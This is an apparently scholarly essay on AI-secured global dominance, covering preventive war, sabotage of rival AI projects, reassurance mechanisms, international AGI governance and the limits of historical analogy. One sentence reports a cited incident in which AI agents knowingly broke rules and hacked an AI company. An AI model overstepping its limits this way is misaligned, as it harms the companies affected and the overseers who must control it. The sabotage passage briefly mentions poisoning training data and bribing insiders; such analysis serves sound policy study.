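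His argument starts with the protection that minor powers lost when the Cold War ended. Before then, a weak state that quarrelled with one superpower could ask the other for protection, as Cuba did. After 1991 there was no second superpower to ask, so a government that refused to give the United States what it wanted had to arm itself, and only nuclear weapons offered dependable protection.

Arming takes time, and the United States may attack a weak state before it finishes. The United States cannot be sure what the weapons are for, and it can attack with little loss now but not once the other state has a bomb, which may be soon. The weak state could avoid an attack by disarming, but then it would have to trust an American promise that no third country could enforce. War may therefore break out even if both sides prefer peace.

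The history of three states that clashed with Washington shows why a weaker state might want nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapon in 2003, and the United States invaded. Libya gave up its weapons programme that year, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and has not been attacked.

Monteiro thought the leader's strategy decides which wars occur. A leader pursuing "defensive dominance" tries to preserve existing borders, alliances and the distribution of power, while one pursuing "offensive dominance" tries to change at least one of them in its favour. Both strategies bring it into conflict with states that resist. The third strategy is disengagement, in which the leader stops policing a region and the states there are freer to fight each other. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, for example, although American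 pressure helped to end that war. Monteiro admitted that the United States had pursued dominance throughout the period, so he had little chance to test his claims about disengagement.

He also chose not to compare unipolarity with other systems, so even if he is right that a world with one great power has its own causes of war, it may not have more war than other systems. He wrote that his theory would no longer apply if the leader became strong enough to control how all other states behaved abroad.

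An AI-secured dominance might well meet that description. A state that could detect and stop every foreign weapons programme would have no reason to fight preventive wars. Monteiro's argument is therefore strongest against a large but incomplete lead, like America's after 1991. The republican objection applies most to a complete lead, because everyone else would live at the leader's mercy even though peace might be secure.

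Nuclear weapons may also explain why other major powers put up with the American lead for so long. Monteiro argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that such a lead could last in a nuclear world, because states that can deter an invasion do not need to match the leader's armies to survive. If AI made it possible to disarm a nuclear power, Russia and China would lose that reassurance and have much stronger reasons to resist than they had in the 1990s.

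### Thirteen years of war in twenty-two

Monteiro's best-known evidence is that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after 1989. He counted four wars: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. By his figures, this period made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's time at war.

The count is correct but depends heavily on one conflict. Kuwait and Kosovo contribute a year each, and the eleven years from 2001 to 2011 would all count because of Afghanistan even if the Iraq war had never happened. The war in Afghanistan began because al-Qaeda, a terrorist group based there, attacked the United States, which is a different cause from a weak state arming itself because it has no patron. The comparison with all of American history also favors his case, since the United States was not a world power for much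 of it. Counting Korea and Vietnam in the same way gives about 13 years of war in the 44 years before 1989, so the share of time at war still roughly doubled, from 30 to 59 percent.

However, time at war is a poor measure of the harm wars do. Fewer than 7,000 American troops died in the four wars up to the end of 2011, compared with about 58,000 in Vietnam alone. Judged by American deaths, unipolarity looks much safer than the Cold War.

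But this reply is also biased, because a dominant state can fight for years while suffering little itself. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of violent deaths, had recorded more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians killed by the time American troops left in 2011, many of them by insurgents and militias. When few of the stronger side's soldiers die, long wars may even be easier to continue, because voters at home are so little affected.

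### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

If balancing fails once the leader is far enough ahead, rivals who expect that should act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals will do so. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI when they published the paper.

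Hendrycks and his co-authors start from two possible outcomes of a state's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. If the state loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Since both outcomes threaten their survival, the rivals have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which to expect. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

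The rivals would probably begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or bribe insiders to damage the system. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. A centralized American project in the desert would be visible to satellites, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Putting the computers underground would take three to five times as long, which would give saboteurs more time.

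Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as mostly good news, because the threat of sabotage could deter any state from trying for a monopoly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the stand-off would be stable. Rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects, which may become harder if AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips. Security must also be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in this stand-off and in an American bid for control. They rate it as low only under an international halt to advanced AI, which their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours.

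In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence while granting its supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They ask how a state could reach superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and find only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the chips and electricity involved. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, in which case they must be close behind. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work is thus the situation most likely to provoke an attack.

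Their solution is mutual restraint. In their numerical example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine.

That is a very low bar, and it depends on Katzke and Futerman valuing a lone victory at only 2, which reflects how dangerous they think it would be. For someone who values it at 9, restraint makes sense only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. Someone who values it at more than 10 would race regardless. The model makes clear that the two camps disagree about the value of winning alone, but it can't be used to determine which camp is right.

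### Would a rival really attack?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of expert opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette's research for RAND, an American policy institute, in saying that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an apparently harmless activity in a country with nuclear weapons. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not do enough damage.

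A potential attacker would also have to be confident of several things at once. Patell and Guest point out that a foreign government may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy other states. If a government gave each of these a 50 percent chance, given the earlier ones, the outcome it feared would have only a one in eight chance. It might also expect to catch up later.

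History supports the sceptics more than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The paper notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The attacks that went ahead were on states without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, for example, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

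Rendall and colleagues note, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to attack a rival whose AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. China claims Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so competition over AI could also make that dispute more dangerous.

Judging who is ahead may be hard as well. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are unreliable. An AI lead could be as large as the American lead Wohlforth described without being as obvious, and two rivals might then each expect to win.

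Covert sabotage therefore seems much more likely than open war, at least in the near future. The reasons to expect calm are mostly that governments will doubt the threat and delay acting on it, and these reasons would weaken as AI systems improved. A government that dismisses superintelligence today might change its mind after watching a rival's systems do a decade of research in a year.

### Harm in the race and harm after it

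Preventive war and sabotage are harms that come from seeking dominance. They provide little evidence about life under the power that wins, and they would not occur if no one tried to stop its rise. The United States became the only superpower in 1991 because its rival collapsed, and no one fought a war to prevent it.

States can also avoid these costs by not racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if Beijing comes to believe the story, it may start racing for fear of being overtaken, and the United States might not win.

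Loss of control is harder to attribute to the race alone. A race makes it more likely. Rendall and colleagues say AI systems already knowingly break rules, and cite reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But slowing down might not remove the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every army and every other AI would probably have improved very suddenly, leaving little time to test whether earlier methods of control still worked. If people lost control, the damage would continue long after the race ended.

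Other harms begin only once someone has won. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower Congress and the courts, which weakens the usual argument from Aschenbrenner and others that the United States should win because of its democratic institutions. Very few people would control such a system, perhaps a single company, a project leader or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. If nothing could effectively limit such power, they write, the best case might be "enlightened despotism". American citizens would then depend, like everyone else, on the goodwill of whoever controlled the system.

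## The case that restraint and consent decide the outcome

Dominant states with the same lead can treat weaker states very differently, and a third group of scholars thinks this treatment decides whether the weaker states cooperate or resist. In their account, the United States kept its allies after 1945 because it accepted limits on its power over them, so the allies did not have to rely on American goodwill alone.

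### Why a victor would bind itself

The idea of strategic restraint comes from research on the settlements that followed great wars. In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) compares winning such a war to a windfall of power. The winner can dominate the other states, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept.

He argues that a victor has reason to build an order because it expects its lead to shrink, and rules it negotiates at the height of its power may still favour it decades later. But weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and they could wait for a better deal once it declines. The victor therefore offers to bind itself as well. It joins alliances and organisations with fixed procedures, which give the others a voice and "limit the returns to power". A party that wins an election in a working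 democracy cannot jail the losers or cancel the next vote, so the losers can safely accept defeat. If institutions constrain a victorious state in a similar way, weaker states have less to fear and more reason to consent.

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in each of two periods. By bullying, the victor could take 80 in the first period and 40 in the second, when the others have recovered, but each side would lose 15 per period to the struggle. The victor would end up with 90 and the others with 50. If they agree at the start to split the benefits equally and stop struggling, each side gets 100. The victor gains from the agreement overall, but in the first period it would get 65 by bullying and only 50 under the agreement. Because this gives the victor a reason to break the agreement, the others want binding rules and not just friendly assurances.

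The victor prefers the bargain only because it expects its power to decline. If it could take 80 in both periods, bullying would bring it 130, while the agreement would still bring only 100. By definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage expects to keep its position, so AI could remove the motive for restraint that Ikenberry's argument starts from.

Ikenberry thinks the bargain works best when the victor has a wide lead and the states involved are democracies. A wide lead gives the victor more to offer and makes the others keener to limit its power. Democracies are better able to make commitments that last. He uses this argument to explain why Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO with so little resistance. In his account, they could see that institutions constrained the Western states, which made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

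### Cooperation after the hegemon, and why states obey

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that cooperation can continue after a hegemon declines because international regimes make it easier. Governments that meet regularly under known rules learn what the others are doing, can catch cheats more easily, and do not have to negotiate every deal from scratch. Setting up a regime may require a hegemon, but maintaining one is much easier. For example, the International Monetary Fund lost its job of overseeing fixed exchange rates in the 1970s and carried on as a crisis lender. Keohane had this idea after hearing a talk on transaction costs by Kindleberger, who had insisted that there must be a single stabilizer.

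Keohane, however, had in mind a hegemon that grows weaker. A hegemon that stays strong and turns against its own rules is a harder case, because it can punish states that try to uphold them.

John Ruggie argued in a 1982 article that power cannot explain an order's purpose. Had Germany won the Second World War, it would also have organised the world economy, but on completely different principles. The Western governments that designed the postwar economy shared a purpose that Ruggie called "embedded liberalism". They wanted open trade, but each also wanted room to protect jobs and welfare at home. American power made the order possible, but these governments accepted it because they shared its purpose. That purpose had limits, and McFaul warns in *The International Order Is Not Dead Yet* against romanticising the period, since the Soviet Union and its allies never joined the main economic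 institutions.

David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) treats hegemony as a kind of contract in which a dominant state supplies security and predictable rules, and weaker states accept its right to give certain orders in return. This authority differs from coercion because the weaker state feels some obligation to comply even when no one is threatening it. Lake found that states more closely tied to the United States spent less on their own defence and were more likely to join its wars. Authority takes little effort to exercise, but the leader loses it by giving orders that weaker states never agreed to obey.

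Wohlforth thought the United States was too strong in the 1990s for other states to form an alliance against it, while Ikenberry thought its restraint made such an alliance unnecessary. These explanations are hard to test against each other while the hegemon restrains itself, but they should lead to different predictions about what happens when a strong hegemon stops doing so.

### American conduct since 2025

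Donald Trump's second term comes close to that test. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) argues that the United States was a benevolent hegemon towards its allies during the Cold War, a careless one after 1991, and a predatory one since Trump returned to office. All great powers try to get the better of their rivals, but a predatory hegemon also does this to its allies. It prefers a deal that leaves a partner worse off to one in which both gain but the partner gains more.

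Much of the evidence concerns tariffs. In July 2025, European Union leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping Trump would keep supporting Ukraine. Japan and South Korea promised large investments in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. Trump put a 40 percent tariff on Brazil that month to press its government to pardon Jair Bolsonaro, his ally and Brazil's former president. Brazil refused, and in November Trump lifted some of the tariffs, which had raised American food prices. In August 2025, he raised the tariff on India to 50 percent, partly to punish it for buying Russian oil.

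He also repeatedly said he wanted to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a US ally, and threatened tariffs on European states that opposed him. In December 2025, Danish military intelligence warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force even against allies.

He did use force against weaker adversaries. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The administration also sanctioned senior officials of the International Criminal Court. In October 2025 it threatened governments that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and they postponed the vote for a year. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, a July 2026 essay, also lists American withdrawals from United Nations bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements, and the dismantling of the aid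 agency USAID.

The policy has a serious defence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in January 2025 that the old order no longer served the United States because others were using it against the country. China's share of world goods exports rose from less than 1 percent in 1950 to about 15 percent, while the American share fell from 16 to 8 percent. Allies relied on American protection and spent less on their own armies. In the earlier piracy example, a hegemon whose share of the benefit shrinks from 40 to 25 percent can no longer afford to pay for everyone, so it is prudent to demand contributions. The White House says the pressure has worked, citing new trade deals and promises of investment.

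Walt replies that the investment falls well short of the trillions claimed and may never fully arrive. NATO members had begun to spend more on defence before Trump's re-election, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and tariffs make further increases harder. Others deny that the United States had to give up leading to stay solvent. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, writes that it could still sustain the order but chose not to. The argument from cost justifies asking allies to pay more for their defence, but not threatening to take Greenland or using tariffs to help a friend on trial in Brazil.

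Other states have both given in and looked for alternatives. The European Union signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur, and by late January 2026 was close to one with India. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, set out to double non-US exports within a decade. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, travelled to China for a summit shortly after the August tariffs. In a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries published in July 2025, people viewed the United States more favourably than China in eight countries and less favourably in seven.

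None of this is an alliance against the United States, and Walt does not expect one. Even allies under threat have not joined a rival bloc, so Wohlforth's argument holds up fairly well. But a country that builds new trade routes is harder to threaten next time. Moving supply chains takes years, so a good measure of how much consent the policy has lost may not be available until the 2030s.

Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, reads the tariffs and the strain on NATO as signs that American hegemony is retreating, and then has to ask how the bombing of Iran fits that reading. One answer is that a state can give up the duties of leadership but keep its weapons. This may be the worst combination for weaker states, because they lose the services the leader provided and still face its military power.

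### Did the rules ever bind the United States?

If one president could discard so many commitments so quickly, perhaps they had never bound the country much. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's *After Victory*, Schweller (2001) praised the book's account of how victors used restraint but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really limit a hegemon. Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". For example, it has a veto in the UN Security Council. As Traub notes in *Zero-Sum Nation*, it has only one vote in NATO. But NATO cannot stop a member from fighting a war outside the alliance, as the United States did in Iraq.

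Carney described the order in similar terms at Davos in January 2026. According to *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), he called the idea of a rules-based order "partially false" because the strongest powers exempted themselves when it suited them. He also said American hegemony had helped provide public goods such as open sea lanes.

A rule binds a hegemon only if the hegemon follows it even when it would rather not. For example, President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. But the ruling allowed the European Union to retaliate with tariffs on more than two billion dollars' worth of American goods, and that threat was much of the reason he lifted them. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the organisation's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December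 2019.

The institutions did more than reflect American wishes, because they established when other states could legitimately retaliate and made retaliation easier to organise. But this increased the penalty for breaking the rules only because other states could hurt the United States and Washington let the system operate.

American law provides a separate kind of restraint. In a February interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that collapse had become more likely, but that a president cannot formally leave NATO without Congress and that many institutions would survive until a later government returned to them. He was less hopeful about trust, because other countries have seen Trump return once and know that a president like him could win again.

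### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Weaker states would have much more to fear from a leader with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". They want to protect the United States, since an adversary that expects to be trampled might attack first. They group the possible methods into costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees".

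A costly signal is an action that would harm a government that did not mean what it said. The most familiar kind is "tying hands", in which a government makes a public promise and suffers a penalty if it breaks it. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in reputation and trade by breaking a promise not to attack, and gain 5 by attacking. Breaking the promise would leave it 5 worse off, so other states can believe it. If AI raised the gain from attacking to 1,000, breaking the same promise would leave the United States 990 better off, and other states could no longer believe it. The penalty would have to rise to at least 1,000 to make the promise credible again.

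Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". A promise made today has to restrain a state that will be much stronger later. The penalty for breaking the promise may also shrink as the gain from breaking it grows. States usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate afterward, but a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation can ignore that penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China either, particularly if the country seems to benefit.

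Paying a cost in advance does not help a government show that it is peaceful. Suppose a peaceful government would pay any fee up to 20 to avoid a preventive war. An aggressive government would pay it too, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to win 1,000 later. An adversary therefore cannot learn from the payment which kind of government it faces. Later costs fail for the same reason if the government must pay them whatever it does.

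Patell and Guest have more hope for costs that a government can recover by keeping its word. For example, it could deposit something valuable with a third party, which would return it only if the government behaved. But if the deposit is due back on a fixed date, the government can wait until then and attack. To avoid this, they suggest that the United States could keep its AI chips in another country and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise.

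Their other obstacle, the "type shift problem", is that governments change. An adversary might trust the current president but worry about the next one, or about how the prospect of total dominance would change the current one. In their model, the adversary compares the harm it would suffer by attacking now with the harm of being trampled later, multiplied by its probability. If a preventive war would do the adversary 10 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, it will hold back only while it puts the probability of being trampled at 10 percent or less. At the 5 percent risk per succession used earlier for tyrants, the third change of president would raise that probability to 14 percent.

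This calculation applies to promises that depend on the leader's goodwill. A penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive leader would work whoever was in office, so solving the power shift problem would largely solve this one too. Without such a penalty, other governments have to judge American intentions from American behaviour. Since 2025 they have seen a change of president turn a protector of Denmark into a country that threatened to take its territory.

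Laws could make sudden changes of policy harder. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations, and limiting secrecy around weapons that AI systems design. Existing rules leave large gaps. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

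A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option of attacking. Developers could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for an attack, or that refuse to use them even when the government orders it. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. Adversaries would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems without the safeguard, and that the safe systems would not help build unsafe successors. Removing dangerous abilities could also mean giving up useful ones, since an AI that can do general scientific research can probably help invent weapons.

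The table lists the main technical measures that Patell and Guest discuss. Several of them only make an attack harder or more costly.

| Measure | How it would restrain the leader | What it would need to be credible |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help with an attack | Refusals that the operator cannot override, and proof that there are no secret systems |
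| AI chips kept in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | Enough chips to matter, and a host that can act before the leader takes them back |
| "Active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The leader could not use them to strike first | Sensors that neither side can fool, and few ordinary weapons in the rest of the arsenal |
| Automatic shutdown of the leader's data centres or weapons | A first strike would trigger the penalty without anyone having to decide on it | Reliable detection, and no replacement systems outside the scheme |

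Simpler restrictions are easier to check. A missile that disables itself over Chinese territory only has to detect its location, while an active shield has to determine who started a war. Patell and Guest's example of an automatic penalty comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But that penalty targeted Iran, and the United States faced no equivalent when it left the agreement in 2018.

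Patell and Guest consider it very difficult to fully reassure adversaries who are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them. They think reassurance is easier in the realistic case, where adversaries are unsure. The government with three separate doubts, described earlier, saw a 12.5 percent chance of having such an advantage used against it, just above the 10 percent at which the adversary in the example would start a war. If American restraint lowers the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way from 50 to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 5 percent and the adversary waits. Modest measures could therefore prevent a war even if no one trusted them completely.

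### Sharing control before the lead opens

The alternative to trusting the leader's promises is to give other countries a share of control while the technology is still being built. One model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, writes that the United States could have built the network alone in the 1960s but brought in its allies, largely to win favour in developing countries during the Cold War.

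Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent as new members joined. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent on top of the American share, so the United States could block any decision but could not make the important ones alone. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 percent and began to take management away from an American company.

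The United States made something close to Ikenberry's bargain over satellites. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States gave up later influence in return for quick agreement and early control. Hadshar acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade over AI if it expects its dominance to grow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need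 two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

Voting rules would mean little if the United States could seize the project once it succeeded. Forethought proposes to put half the data centres outside the United States and give every founder's leaders a switch that could shut them all down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and divide them among the founders so that no country could unlock them alone.

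The switches would be credible only if they worked on American soil against the wishes of the American government. Running the model requires usable weights, so the unlocked copy would need protection from the owner of the building that housed it. The founders would also have to verify that no member was secretly training a rival system. Hadshar leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

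Countries outside the project would have much weaker protection. Those that stopped training the most advanced models would get a share of the profits, access to the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Forethought would encourage China to join but would not make it a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse. A promise from nine governments might be somewhat safer for Beijing than a promise from one, but the power shift problem would remain.

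A rival proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and encourage people around the world to buy shares in them. It is more practical, since companies already build AI and sell shares. To be credible, it would need courts to protect foreign shareholders from the companies' home government just when the companies had become vital to that government's power. Even then, a pension fund in Brazil would be entitled to part of the profits but have no say in how the American military used the technology.

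Each of these schemes requires the leader to want something from the others. Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that only the United States and China have the talent, energy and capital to build the most advanced systems. Britain produced the AI company DeepMind, for example, but Google has owned it since 2014. Allies have some leverage because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. Hadshar notes that this dependence could end if the United States builds its own chip industry, or once it owns enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would have to get their share of control before then.

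## The case that past hegemonies are poor evidence about AI

Defenders of primacy, its critics and scholars of restraint all treat past dominant powers as a guide to what dominance through AI would be like. Sceptics think past hegemonies are a poor guide because there are too few of them to show whether dominance by one power is good or bad. They also think AI-secured dominance might differ so much from hegemony that even a long record would be weak evidence about it.

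### A short list of survivors

Only three cases are famous, and two of them, the British and the American, are closely related. The United States began as a group of British colonies and kept Britain's language and much of its law. In 1940 it gave Britain fifty destroyers in return for the right to build bases on British territory in the western Atlantic, and in 1944 American and British officials led the design of the Bretton Woods monetary system. Both countries had elected legislatures, and water separated both from the strongest continental armies. If primacy went fairly well under both, the cause may be something they shared, and a dominant power without it might behave differently.

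Rome, Britain and the United States are also famous partly because their dominance lasted. Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe for only about five years, and Nazi Germany for about four. Neither is usually counted as a hegemon, although both show what a dominant power can do.

Leaving out the failures can greatly distort the record. Suppose ten powers achieve dominance, and five of them rule decently and five brutally. Brutality provokes revolts, so four of the decent orders last but only one of the brutal ones does. Someone who studies only the lasting orders will find that 80 percent of them were decent, though only 50 percent of the original ten were. If AI let a ruler crush any revolt, brutal orders would be as likely to last as decent ones, and the good record of past survivors would be weak evidence of how AI-secured powers would rule.

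Much of the surviving testimony also comes from people who did well under the order. Even the best-known attack on Roman rule, "they make a desert and call it peace", comes from a speech the Roman senator Tacitus wrote for a Caledonian chief. The problem is smaller for Britain and the United States, whose subjects and critics left plenty of writing. But the founders of hegemonic stability theory were nearly all Americans, writing about an order their own country had built.

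### How far three cases should move an opinion

A calculation with assumed inputs illustrates how much these problems weaken the evidence. Nobody has measured any of the inputs.

Suppose someone starts out 50 percent confident that dominance by one power is good on balance, which means odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that the Roman, British and American cases all look favourable, and that a favourable case is 1.75 times as likely if dominance is good as if it is bad. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability using new evidence, each independent case multiplies the odds by 1.75, so three raise them to about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 percent.

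If the cases overlap so much that they count as only one and a half independent cases, the odds rise to 1.75^1.5, or about 2.3 to 1, a probability of about 70 percent.

Now suppose there is only a 40 percent chance that AI-secured dominance belongs to the same class as the historical cases. The estimate is 70 percent if it does and stays at 50 percent if it doesn't, because history then provides no information. The combined estimate is 0.4 × 70 plus 0.6 × 50, or 58 percent. The table shows how this result changes when one input changes at a time.

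| Input | Value used | Result with a lower value | Result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence that dominance is good | 50% | 38% (if 30%) | 76% (if 70%) |
| Chance that AI-secured dominance is in the same class | 40% | 50% (if 0%) | 70% (if 100%) |
| How much likelier a favourable case is if dominance is good | 1.75 times | 53% (if 1.25 times) | 64% (if 3 times) |
| Number of independent cases | 1.5 | 55% (if 1) | 64% (if 3) |

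Starting confidence matters far more than any other input. Two people who begin at 30 and 70 percent end at 38 and 76, so the historical record barely narrows the gap between them. The most important input about history is the chance that AI-secured dominance belongs in the same class as past hegemonies, because it limits the effect of all the others. If that chance is 40 percent, even conclusive proof that past dominance was good would raise a starting confidence of 50 percent only to 70.

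The example also favours defenders of primacy. Critics would count at least one of the three cases as unfavourable. One unfavourable case would cancel a favourable one of equal strength, so three independent cases would give 64 percent instead of 84, before any discount for relevance. And if AI-secured dominance differs in kind from past hegemonies, it may be worse than they were. Someone who gave it only a 30 percent chance of being good if it differs in kind would end up at 46 percent overall.

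More historical research would therefore help less than a good answer to the sceptics' other question, whether AI-secured dominance resembles hegemony at all.

### Leading states or ruling them

A hegemon leads states that remain independent. Britain, for example, could not even get Germany to lower its tariffs. A singleton could end that independence. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) includes effective control over taxation and the allocation of territory among a singleton's powers.

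Bostrom points out that a world of many states has ways to limit the damage when one of them goes wrong. Competitors may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, useful technology may reach it from abroad, and more successful societies give its reformers something to copy. Around three million people, for example, left East Germany for the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and comparison with West Germany helped bring the regime down in 1989. People under a bad singleton would have no other society to move to or compare with their own. Every historical hegemon ruled in a world with other societies in it, so its record includes the effects of these outside corrections.

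A singleton could still be good. Bostrom writes that it could deliberately preserve a variety of societies and might act so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. It could also prevent arms races that independent states cannot stop. He thinks one will probably form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. But that trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because the European empires broke up.

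Theories of hegemony also assume that states have no ruler above them. In offensive realism, for example, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers seek as much power as they can get because no one else will protect them. He thought oceans made it practically impossible for one state to dominate the world, unless it gained clear nuclear superiority. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* brings AI and global hegemony into this theory, and Rendall and colleagues cite it for the idea that AI could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy. If that happened, offensive realism could not predict what came next, because the insecurity that drives states in the theory would be gone.

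Gilpin's and Organski's theories have a similar problem, since both describe a cycle in which a leader declines and a challenger rises. Carayannis and Draper (2023) describe the possibility that a state with artificial general intelligence could prevent any rival from developing it. That would be an "end point" to military and economic competition, leaving no challenger whose rise either theory could explain.

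In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people need protection from both anarchy, where nothing restrains the states around them, and hierarchy, where nothing restrains the ruler above them. He traced a republican tradition that tries to avoid both by having political units restrain one another, as the American states did under their early constitution. On this view, if AI turned anarchy into hierarchy, the most relevant evidence would be the history of despotic governments and of attempts to limit them, and the Pax Britannica would matter much less.

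Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Such extreme scepticism undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism, because someone who cannot foresee anything about such a world has no reason to expect tyranny there.

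Some people who expect AI to produce "military unipolarity" describe something between hegemony and world government, and stress that it would be stronger than American primacy in 2000. The United States was far ahead of China then, but it could not easily have stopped a Chinese AI programme by force, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have reacted with its own nuclear weapons. They expect the winner of an AI race, or a coalition formed by treaty, to hold a worldwide monopoly on violence one day. It would use AI to make sure no one secretly built terrible weapons or more powerful AI, and would ideally leave countries sovereign in everything else.

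The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. A power that held such a monopoly everywhere would come close to being the only state. France and Brazil might keep their parliaments, schools and taxes, but only as Scotland and California do, under a larger power that controlled military force. Past hegemons did not have this kind of control over other great powers.

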